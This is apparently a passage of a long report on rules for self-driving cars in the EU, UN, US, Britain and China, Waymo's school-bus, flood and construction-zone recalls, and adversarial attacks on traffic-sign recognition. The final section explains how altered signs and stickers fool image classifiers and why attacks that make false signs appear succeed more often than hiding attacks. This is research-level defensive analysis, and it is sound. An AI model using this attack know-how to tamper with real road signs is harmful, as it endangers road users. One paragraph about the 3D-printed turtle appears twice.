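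Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026, but the classification rule for AI in products applies only from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, confirms this timetable. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any vehicle act under Article 107 or Article 109 since July.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and says they will not be binding even when final. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reported in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the final version was due by the end of the year. It does not appear to have been published yet. The draft predates the Omnibus and gives the previous version of the vehicle exception, without Article 60a, so anyone who relies on the draft alone will get the list of applicable articles wrong.

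### The EU rules that bind driverless cars now

The EU had binding rules for driverless vehicles before it had an AI Act. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets out how authorities approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. It covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a driverless taxi does; driving a fixed route between two hubs; and parking without a driver in a suitable car park.

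Before approving a system, the authority examines its design and documentation, audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks whether the simulations are credible, and tests the system on a track and on the road. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the system performs in service. These steps overlap with much of what the AI Act would require for risk management, documentation and monitoring, which strengthens the argument that car makers did not need the same duties twice.

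When the regulation appeared, EU approval for such vehicles was available only for small series, with a limit for passenger cars of 1,500 vehicles per type per year. The Commission has since amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/481. Neither text fulfils the duty in Article 109. The original is two years older than the AI Act, and the amendment's number indicates that it was adopted well before the Omnibus, when Article 109 did not yet apply. The next revision will be the first to show what "taken into account" means in practice.

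### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body in Geneva that writes common vehicle rules, adopted requirements for automated driving. It adopted two near-identical sets because its members belong to two treaties. Neither set covers driver assistance. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, describes the votes, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) and *ADS* (2026) summarise the texts.

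| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote | Unanimous; more than half of the parties took part | 13 countries in favour, among them the United States, Canada and China |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Effect of approval in one country | Other parties that apply the regulation accept it | None abroad |
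| How it becomes binding | By treaty, after a period for objections | Only through each country's own law |

A manufacturer must build a safety case, like those described in UL 4600, to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer monitors them and reports to the authorities. Each vehicle also stores safety-relevant data. A proposed amendment of May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would set the recording window for images at seven seconds before and after an event.

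The rules classify driving features by whether they rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) or not (ADSF-2). A motorway pilot that lets its owner read until it sounds an alert would be ADSF-1, and a robotaxi's feature would be ADSF-2. The split resembles the line between SAE Levels 3 and 4, but it has direct legal consequences. For ADSF-1, the manufacturer must show that the warning works and that the person can realistically respond to it. For ADSF-2, the manufacturer can't assign any part of the fallback to a passenger, so the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

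According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the forum also amended roughly 90 older regulations that assumed a driver, so that authorities can apply them to vehicles without conventional driver controls.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also notes that it has no single performance metric. This approach suits the problem of unknown scenarios, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the people who read the safety case.

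Mutual recognition makes that judgement matter more. If one authority accepts a weak safety case, other countries that apply Regulation No. 185 have to accept the vehicle. In January, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities receiving an approval from elsewhere, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country with demanding assessors could therefore have to rely on a less experienced authority abroad. The country would still control its own traffic law, which determines whether a car may drive itself on public roads.

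A shared guide to interpretation could narrow the differences between authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) adds explanations and examples to the legal text, and the drafters planned a refined version for September. In October the United Kingdom submitted a list of technical and drafting problems to fix in the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology, and the list of problems supports that view.

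### When the UN rules take effect

Reports of the June vote gave conflicting dates for the rules' entry into force. UN News expected it in about a month, while the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected it in January 2027, according to a report carried by CTV News.

Regulation No. 185 should enter into force around 30 January 2027. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. A single country can still opt out by giving notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it. The one-month estimate may have come from confusing the objection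 period with the time between the vote and the notice, which was roughly a month.

At the end of 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force and no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. The GTR, by contrast, falls under the 1998 Agreement, so the vote itself places it in a global register. A country that voted in favour must then put the text through its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt it.

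### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

The United States voted for the GTR, and its delegate said in January that the government intended to publish the draft for public comment. Adopting the GTR would mean fitting a safety-case system into US regulation, which does not require approval of cars before sale. Under a 1966 federal statute, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA may test or audit the vehicles later, and can seek a recall if a vehicle does not meet a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

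American law has no counterpart to the high-risk label. The federal standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, so a car can comply with them even if its software drives badly. Federal regulators address bad driving mainly through their power over defects, which covers even software that works as its programmers intended. Waymo's recall over flooded roads was an example. States decide separately whether a driverless service may operate, so California's motor vehicle department could bar Waymo's cars from freeways.

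The standards do restrict driverless vehicles that have no controls for a human. The braking standard for cars, for example, is written for vehicles with a foot pedal. Zoox certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads, on the condition that Zoox remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met the federal standards. The exemption excused the missing equipment but did not certify that the software could drive.

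Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals, raises the same question about the limits of self-certification. An audit of a self-certified car examines a claim the manufacturer has already made. A European authority that finds the evidence insufficient can withhold approval, while an American regulator in the same position still has to establish a violation or a defect.

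This lets companies put new designs on the road quickly, and a recall can reach a whole fleet through a software update within days. It also means that evidence of a defect often comes from incidents in public traffic. This weakness is greatest for rare errors. If software makes a fatal mistake once in many millions of kilometres, a regulator that waits for a pattern may not act until several people have died.

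### The legal driver in Britain and the test scenarios in China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts instead from who is legally responsible once the car is driving. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Lane assistance, which EU law probably labels high-risk, fails this test because it needs a driver to keep watch.

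Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act classifies features by the human's role, much as the UN rules do. If a feature needs a "user-in-charge", that person is immune from prosecution for most offences arising from how the car drives itself, but must respond to a request to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a feature needs nobody in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that would mislead people into thinking the car can drive itself. Ministers must set safety principles that require the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Most of this awaits secondary legislation, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

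China has chosen a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026. In late June, Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported that the industry ministry had finished drafting the standard and was seeking approval for it. According to the newspaper, the draft covers the core of the GTR and adds more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and rules on training and informing users to prevent misuse.

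The Chinese drafters also added a common set of standardised test scenarios to the UN's mix of simulation, track and road tests. Manufacturers would face the same situations, so an assessor could compare their results directly, which is difficult when their safety cases use different evidence. But developers can tune their systems to published scenarios, so the fixed tests are most useful as a minimum requirement that a manufacturer cannot avoid by submitting a weak safety case.

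## Misread signs, signals and road conditions

An autonomous car can misjudge an ordinary road without any attacker or broken part, and standardised tests catch only the errors their designers thought to include. The car may miss a sign, misread it, or read it correctly and then do the wrong thing. Better cameras will not help with the last kind of error, which is common. Waymo's own accounts of its school-bus and flood recalls describe cars that recognised the hazard and drove on anyway.

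### Where the error can occur

| Error | Example | Part of the system at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Not detecting the sign | A parked van hides a stop sign until the car is 10 metres away | Perception |
| Misclassifying it | The model reads a worn "30" as "80" | Perception |
| Assigning it to the wrong lane | The car applies an exit ramp's 40 km/h limit to the motorway | Perception of position, or the map |
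| Missing its condition | The car ignores a school limit that applies only while a lamp flashes | Perception of the lamp or small print, or the rule that uses it |
| Resolving a map conflict wrongly | The map holds last month's limit, and the car trusts it over a road crew's temporary sign | The software that combines sources |
| Planning wrongly | The car recognises a stop signal, stops, and moves off too early | Prediction or planning |

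A vehicle can identify a sign correctly and still assign it to the wrong lane. A camera gives the sign's direction, and software has to estimate its position. At 60 metres, an error of three degrees shifts that estimate sideways by about three metres, nearly the width of a lane. The system also needs several frames to tell whether a lamp is flashing, even when the images are sharp, because the lamp is dark in many of them. If it checks only one frame, it may conclude that the lamp is off.

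Several causes of misreading are perceptual. Occlusion (something blocking the view) and glare remove information from the image. Training on clean signs cannot restore that information, but a map or a second camera might. Wear changes the image by fading colours and breaking up digits.

Signs with rare designs or from unfamiliar regions may differ from the training examples even when the camera image is clear. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards. Near the Irish border, a "60" in a red circle means 60 miles an hour on one side and 60 kilometres an hour on the other, with small lettering to mark the difference. A car that reads the number correctly but assumes miles instead of kilometres could set its limit more than 50% too high.

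High scores on sign-recognition tests are weak evidence that a vehicle will avoid most of these errors. In the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a model sorts images already cropped around a sign into 43 types. Models have scored above 99 per cent on it for over a decade. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find the sign in a full street scene, identify which lane it governs, or determine whether it applies at that hour.

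Evidence from cars on sale is more limited. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that tests in Belgium and Denmark suggest Teslas with supervised self-driving software can have difficulty reading and obeying speed limits and road signs. It also reports that one car in Copenhagen drove onto a cycle path. The Swedish article is evidence that the problem exists, but it gives no error rates from which to estimate how common it is.

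### The time budget

The car also has to recognise a sign early enough to brake for it. If half a second passes at 50 km/h between the moment the sign becomes readable and the moment the brakes take hold, the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to slow. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 24.1 metres. The sign therefore has to become readable at least about 31 metres before the point where the car must stop.

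Harder braking makes up for only some of the lost distance. Below about 21 metres, even near-maximum braking of 7 m/s² will not stop the car at the line.

A system that processes ten images a second and waits for five consistent detections before acting uses up the entire half-second. If a hedge hides the sign until the car is 40 metres away, the system has about 0.65 seconds to spare. Waiting for more images reduces false alarms, such as braking for a stop sign printed on a poster, but leaves less distance in which to stop.

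The faster a car travels, the farther away it must recognise a sign to stop in time, and the fewer pixels the sign covers in the camera image. With a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is about 40 pixels wide at 31 metres, but only 11 pixels wide at 110 metres, the distance a car might need to react and brake from 100 km/h. Lettering 10 centimetres high on a plate that gives school hours is only about five pixels tall even at 31 metres, so a car may recognise a sign in time but still be too far away to read when it applies.

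### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out on an arm while children get on or off. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop for them, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its entire left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The agency rated the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents as high, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

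Austin had better records because its school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a November letter now in NHTSA's investigation file, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. One recording showed a car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

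Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, and five of the 19 violations came after that letter. Waymo did not finish installing the update across its fleet until 17 November, so these five violations do not prove that it failed. By 1 December, however, the district had recorded a 20th violation. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children board and leave buses, and Waymo refused.

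In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing Austin's total to 24, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

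NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

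Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the update and the query. Even if weekly incidents had fallen by 70 per cent, those 36 weeks would have produced about as many incidents as 11 weeks at the old rate, still more than the nine weeks before the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out that the agency marked the total as confidential, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do the real calculation.

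The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem. Waymo's reply is harder to weigh because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and school buses run much less in summer. Violations may therefore have occurred even in a period without citations. In a city like Austin, where every bus has a camera, several months of term without citations would still be good evidence of improvement.

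### What caused the violations

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the cars' behaviour to a software change rather than a failure to see the stop arm. The company had designed its ADS to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system could classify a car that was already yielding to a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

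On this account, the car perceived the scene correctly, but a prediction error led to a planning error. No component had failed, so engineers would treat the error as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. A car should not obstruct a bus, but it also should not pass one that is loading children. These reasonable rules can conflict, and the update gave priority to staying stopped.

Waymo's explanation probably does not cover every case. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by the time of its letter. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine "since May 2025", a count that begins months before the August release. Austin's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that some cars did not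 stop before approaching a bus, whereas the recall concerns cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off too early.

Perception problems may have contributed to some of the later incidents. On 12 January the stopped car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and drove on after the worker wrongly answered no, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The question suggests that the system had not determined on its own whether the lights were active. Waymo also told Fox 7 Austin that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help with a perception problem, but collecting it doesn't establish that there was one.

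The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, had not determined a probable cause when it published that preliminary account in March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the purpose of NHTSA's query, which is to "identify the causes" of the incidents after the update. Some of the 2025 violations therefore have a documented decision error behind them, but the later ones have no established cause.

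### Floods, roadworks and school zones

The flood recall is a clearer case of a car detecting a hazard but responding wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May for 3,791 vehicles, describes a defect that might cause the car to slow but not stop on faster roads.

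Water is also hard to judge because its surface hides its depth. The ADS has to choose an action while it is unsure, and stopping for every puddle on a 40 mph road would be dangerous too. Waymo's first remedy avoided the choice by using weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

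Six times in April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones that they had not recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to failing to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It is therefore unclear how many of the seven cars recognised the construction zone before entering it.

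The recall, filed in June, covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's amended July version, the remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition and changing the priorities. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down under uncertainty is sensible because it limits the harm even when the other two measures fail. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

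California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the freeway ban on 11 November over two incidents. The three cars entered the construction zone on 5 November, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The attempt to get around highway patrol vehicles came the next day, on Interstate 280. In the statement quoted by CBS News, the department called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working.

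The department added that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for similar incidents in May. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will stay until the company shows it has corrected the deficiencies.

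Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). His explanation fits the traffic break, in which several police cars drive slowly across the lanes to tell drivers to stay behind, without any sign. But this is an outside expert's interpretation, and no published investigation has yet established why the driverless cars behaved as they did in November.

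Even less is known about Tesla's robotaxis. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones with no human driving. The petition cites three social media videos and four incidents in NHTSA's database, and there are no reports of crashes or injuries. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite de velocidad frente a escuelas* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1,000 vehicles, which may include cars not in daily use. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to accept or reject the petition, and a formal investigation would start only if it accepts.

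If the allegation is right, almost any row of the table could explain it. The cars might miss the sign or the flashing lamp, rely on a map without school hours, or recognise the limit and drive faster anyway. The consequences for a child in the road are the same whichever explanation is correct. With the same delay and braking as before, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 38 metres from 35 mph.

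### One error in every car

Human drivers make these mistakes too. By January, Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing buses, 24 of them to Waymo. Travis Pickford, the force's assistant chief, pointed out that about 98 per cent of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because its software was driving many cars, while each of the other drivers was probably driving one. Still, a fine may change one person's habits, whereas a fleet repeats its error until engineers change the software.

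Shared software also makes errors cluster, because cars with the same software and much the same view do not err independently. If ten cars each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading a confusing lane closure, the chance of seven or more misreading it would be less than one in a billion billion. Seven Waymos did enter closed lanes on a single day in May.

If *N* cars meet a scene and each errs with probability *p*, the expected number of errors is *Np*, whether or not the errors are independent. The variance is *Np*(1 − *p*) if the errors are independent, but *N*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is *N* times as large, if the cars all succeed or all fail together. Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and human errors are not fully independent either, since a badly placed sign misleads many people. Even so, a fleet with a low average error rate can have days with very many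 errors.

This also weakens some of the evidence in a safety case. The 30,000 successful encounters needed to show that an error is rare must be independent, and 30,000 passes through the same junction in the same weather are much closer to one repeated test than to 30,000 separate ones.

Software repairs also reach the whole fleet. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the school-bus fault on 22 September 2025, without any citation, and every affected car had the new software 56 days later. No campaign aimed at human drivers could change the behaviour of thousands of them so uniformly. Updates can also introduce faults, as the August release did when it caused a previously harmless courtesy rule to lead cars to pass loading buses. Installing updates in stages gives engineers a chance to notice such side effects before they reach the whole fleet.

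A repair sent to the whole fleet may still leave every car only partly fixed, as the later school-bus violations and the November freeway incidents suggest. Restricting where the fleet may drive is often quicker than a repair and easier to verify. Waymo limited driving near flood-prone roads on the day its car entered the water, but it was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall 16 days later.

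## Altered road signs that deceive image recognition

An attacker can deliberately cause errors similar to the accidental ones described so far, by altering a sign or putting up a picture that a camera system mistakes for one. Researchers have done this to their own image models since 2017, but production cars have proved harder to fool. When one team tested the best-known ways of hiding a sign on four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed. Attacks that make a false sign appear have had more success, and a memory built into many cars partly explains the difference.

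### A small change that raises the error

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the basic version, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that people still see a stop sign. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit, instead minimises the loss for that answer.

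The developer trains the model to lower the loss, and the attacker then adjusts the image to raise it while leaving the model unchanged. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combines both in one formula, in which the developer looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst permitted change to the image. This formula is the basis of adversarial training, one of the defences.

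Small changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a simple model computes its stop-sign score as a weighted sum of the 30,000 values in a small colour image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value up or down by one brightness step at random would typically shift the score by about 1.7, because most of the changes cancel. If an attacker chooses each direction so that every change moves the score the same way, the score shifts by 300. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work. A model can therefore tolerate dirt and camera noise and still fail on a pattern designed to fool it.

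The attacker needs the model, or something close to it, to choose those directions. Car makers do not publish their models, so an attacker would usually design the change on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the model in the car.

### From an image file to a printed sign

A change that works in an image file often stops working when it is printed and filmed from a moving car. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the picture, and the angle and light change. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and the attacker cannot control the background. The camera may also miss fine detail. With the example camera from the previous section, one pixel covers nearly two centimetres of a sign 31 metres away, so any finer pattern blurs.

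Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the calculation. In terms of the loss, the attacker no longer maximises it for one image but maximises its average over many transformed versions:

maximise E[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + δ)), *y*)], averaged over transformations *t*

Each *t* stands for a possible variation in how the object appears in the model's input, such as a rotation, a change of scale or dimmer light. An alteration with a high average loss works from many viewpoints. It also tends to be easier to see, because working under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger alteration.

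The method worked on real objects. The team 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2.

Researchers 3D-printed a model turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2.

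### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar average to road signs, using photographs of real signs and simulated changes. They trained two classifiers. One sorted images into 17 common American signs with 91 per cent accuracy, and the other was trained on the German benchmark with American stop signs swapped in.

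In the laboratory, the researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The first classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time, though sometimes narrowly. In one position, its confidence was 37 per cent for that label and 31 per cent for "stop". The researchers then fixed a phone to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph. The attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled, while the classifier recognised an unaltered sign in every sampled frame. Against the second classifier, the stickers worked in 80 per cent of the laboratory positions and 87.5 per cent of the drive-by frames.

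The experiment did not involve a self-driving car, although newspapers reported that stickers could confuse one. The phone recorded video, and the researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand before classifying it. With rougher automatic crops, the stickers produced the intended label in 70 per cent of cases on one classifier and 60 per cent on the other, and most of the remaining answers were also wrong. The researchers did not test any of the other steps between the camera and the brakes. The laboratory distances were also well short of the 31 metres, approximately, at which a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to recognise a stop sign.

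*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that vehicles more commonly use detectors, which find objects in a scene, than classifiers. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that another group showed these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and several of the same colleagues then adapted the method to attack a detector.

Newer classifiers still have this weakness, at least at close range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the 2017 method to a real speed-limit sign, and four standard models read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. A new training method raised the number of correct readings to 12. The longest distance tested was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

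### Tests on production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove a production car around a test track lined with altered speed-limit signs. About 40 per cent of the signs fooled the car's sign recognition, and they did so on almost every lap. The team had screened about 1,500 designs and printed only the most promising, so the 40 per cent figure does not apply to altered signs in general. They also counted freezing the system for about a minute as a success.

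Later research has concentrated instead on hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the system detect a sign that is not there. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not reveal which four they used.

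One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack. They reproduced three published attacks, which were a 2018 version of Eykholt's stickers and attacks from 2019 and 2022. They designed each attack on two substitute models, which produced six altered versions of each sign and 30 combinations of altered version and function. They drove past every version three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

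Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and neither attack worked when the team designed it on the other substitute model. The 2022 attack failed on all four cars, although it had the best record on research models, at 89.8 per cent, and had fooled an unidentified production car in its original paper.

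Three runs are too few to draw a conclusion about any single combination, because an attack that succeeds 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row about one time in twenty. But 28 such results make it very unlikely that these attacks work on production cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

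### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues then investigated why so many attacks had failed. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. The team call this spatial memorisation. Once the system has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its location until the car passes that location, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

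| Car | Hiding attacks that worked on stop signs | Hiding attacks that worked on speed limits | Remembers a hidden sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | No such function | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | No such function | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | No such function | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memory makes hiding attacks harder because a car that detects a sign even briefly can remember it. But memory cannot fully explain the results, since the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models must also matter, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect them. They present memory only as a possible major factor.

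### Why one detection can decide the outcome

Suppose a car takes 30 images as it approaches a sign and stores the sign after a single detection. A hiding attack has to work in all 30 images, so one that works in 90 per cent of images has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, chance of success. An appearing attack needs to work only once. Even if it works in just 10 per cent of images, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

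This calculation assumes that each image is an independent trial. In practice, neighbouring frames show nearly the same view in the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. The calculation also assumes that one frame is enough. The cars stored a sign after seeing it for a second, the shortest time the team tried, but nobody outside the manufacturers knows how many frames within that second had to agree. Changing either assumption changes the answer completely:

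| Assumption | Hiding attack that works in 90% of frames | Appearing attack that works in 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames, one detection is enough | 4% | 96% |
| Independent frames, three detections in a row needed | 97% | 3% |
| All frames succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |

Requiring several consistent detections protects the car against brief false signs but makes real signs easier to hide. An attack's average success rate per frame is therefore not enough for an outsider to predict what the car will display.

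Wang and colleagues' own estimate uses longer units than single frames. They divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack works in stretch *i* with probability *fᵢ*, the two success rates are:

hiding: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₘ*

appearing: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *fₘ*)

The first two of the study's seven observations come from the cars: a published attack can defeat a production function reliably but does not generalise, and spatial memorisation is common. The other five come from applying these formulas, mostly to earlier attacks that the team printed and measured again outdoors with research models:

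3. Hiding is never easier than appearing if both work equally well in each stretch. With five stretches and a 50 per cent chance in each, hiding succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time and appearing 96.9 per cent.
4. Even when the attacker knows the model, memory greatly weakens hiding attacks. The three attacks averaged between 47.5 and 87.1 per cent per frame, but between 5.2 and 45.1 per cent with memory.
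5. After transfer to six other research models, the average for hiding fell from 39.1 per cent per frame to 12.6 per cent with memory.
6. Memory can reverse a comparison. Frame by frame, with a known model, the 2019 paper's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its appearing attack. With memory, hiding succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time and appearing 87.6 per cent.
7. Some refinements hardly matter. One raised an appearing attack's average by 22 percentage points per frame, but with memory the simpler version already succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time.

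The formulas also suggest that the production-car test may have understated the attacks' success at normal speeds. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, which gave the car more time to detect the sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed, compared with just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack hides the sign in 90 per cent of one-second stretches, the formula gives a success rate of 24 per cent at 5 mph and 79 per cent at 30 mph.

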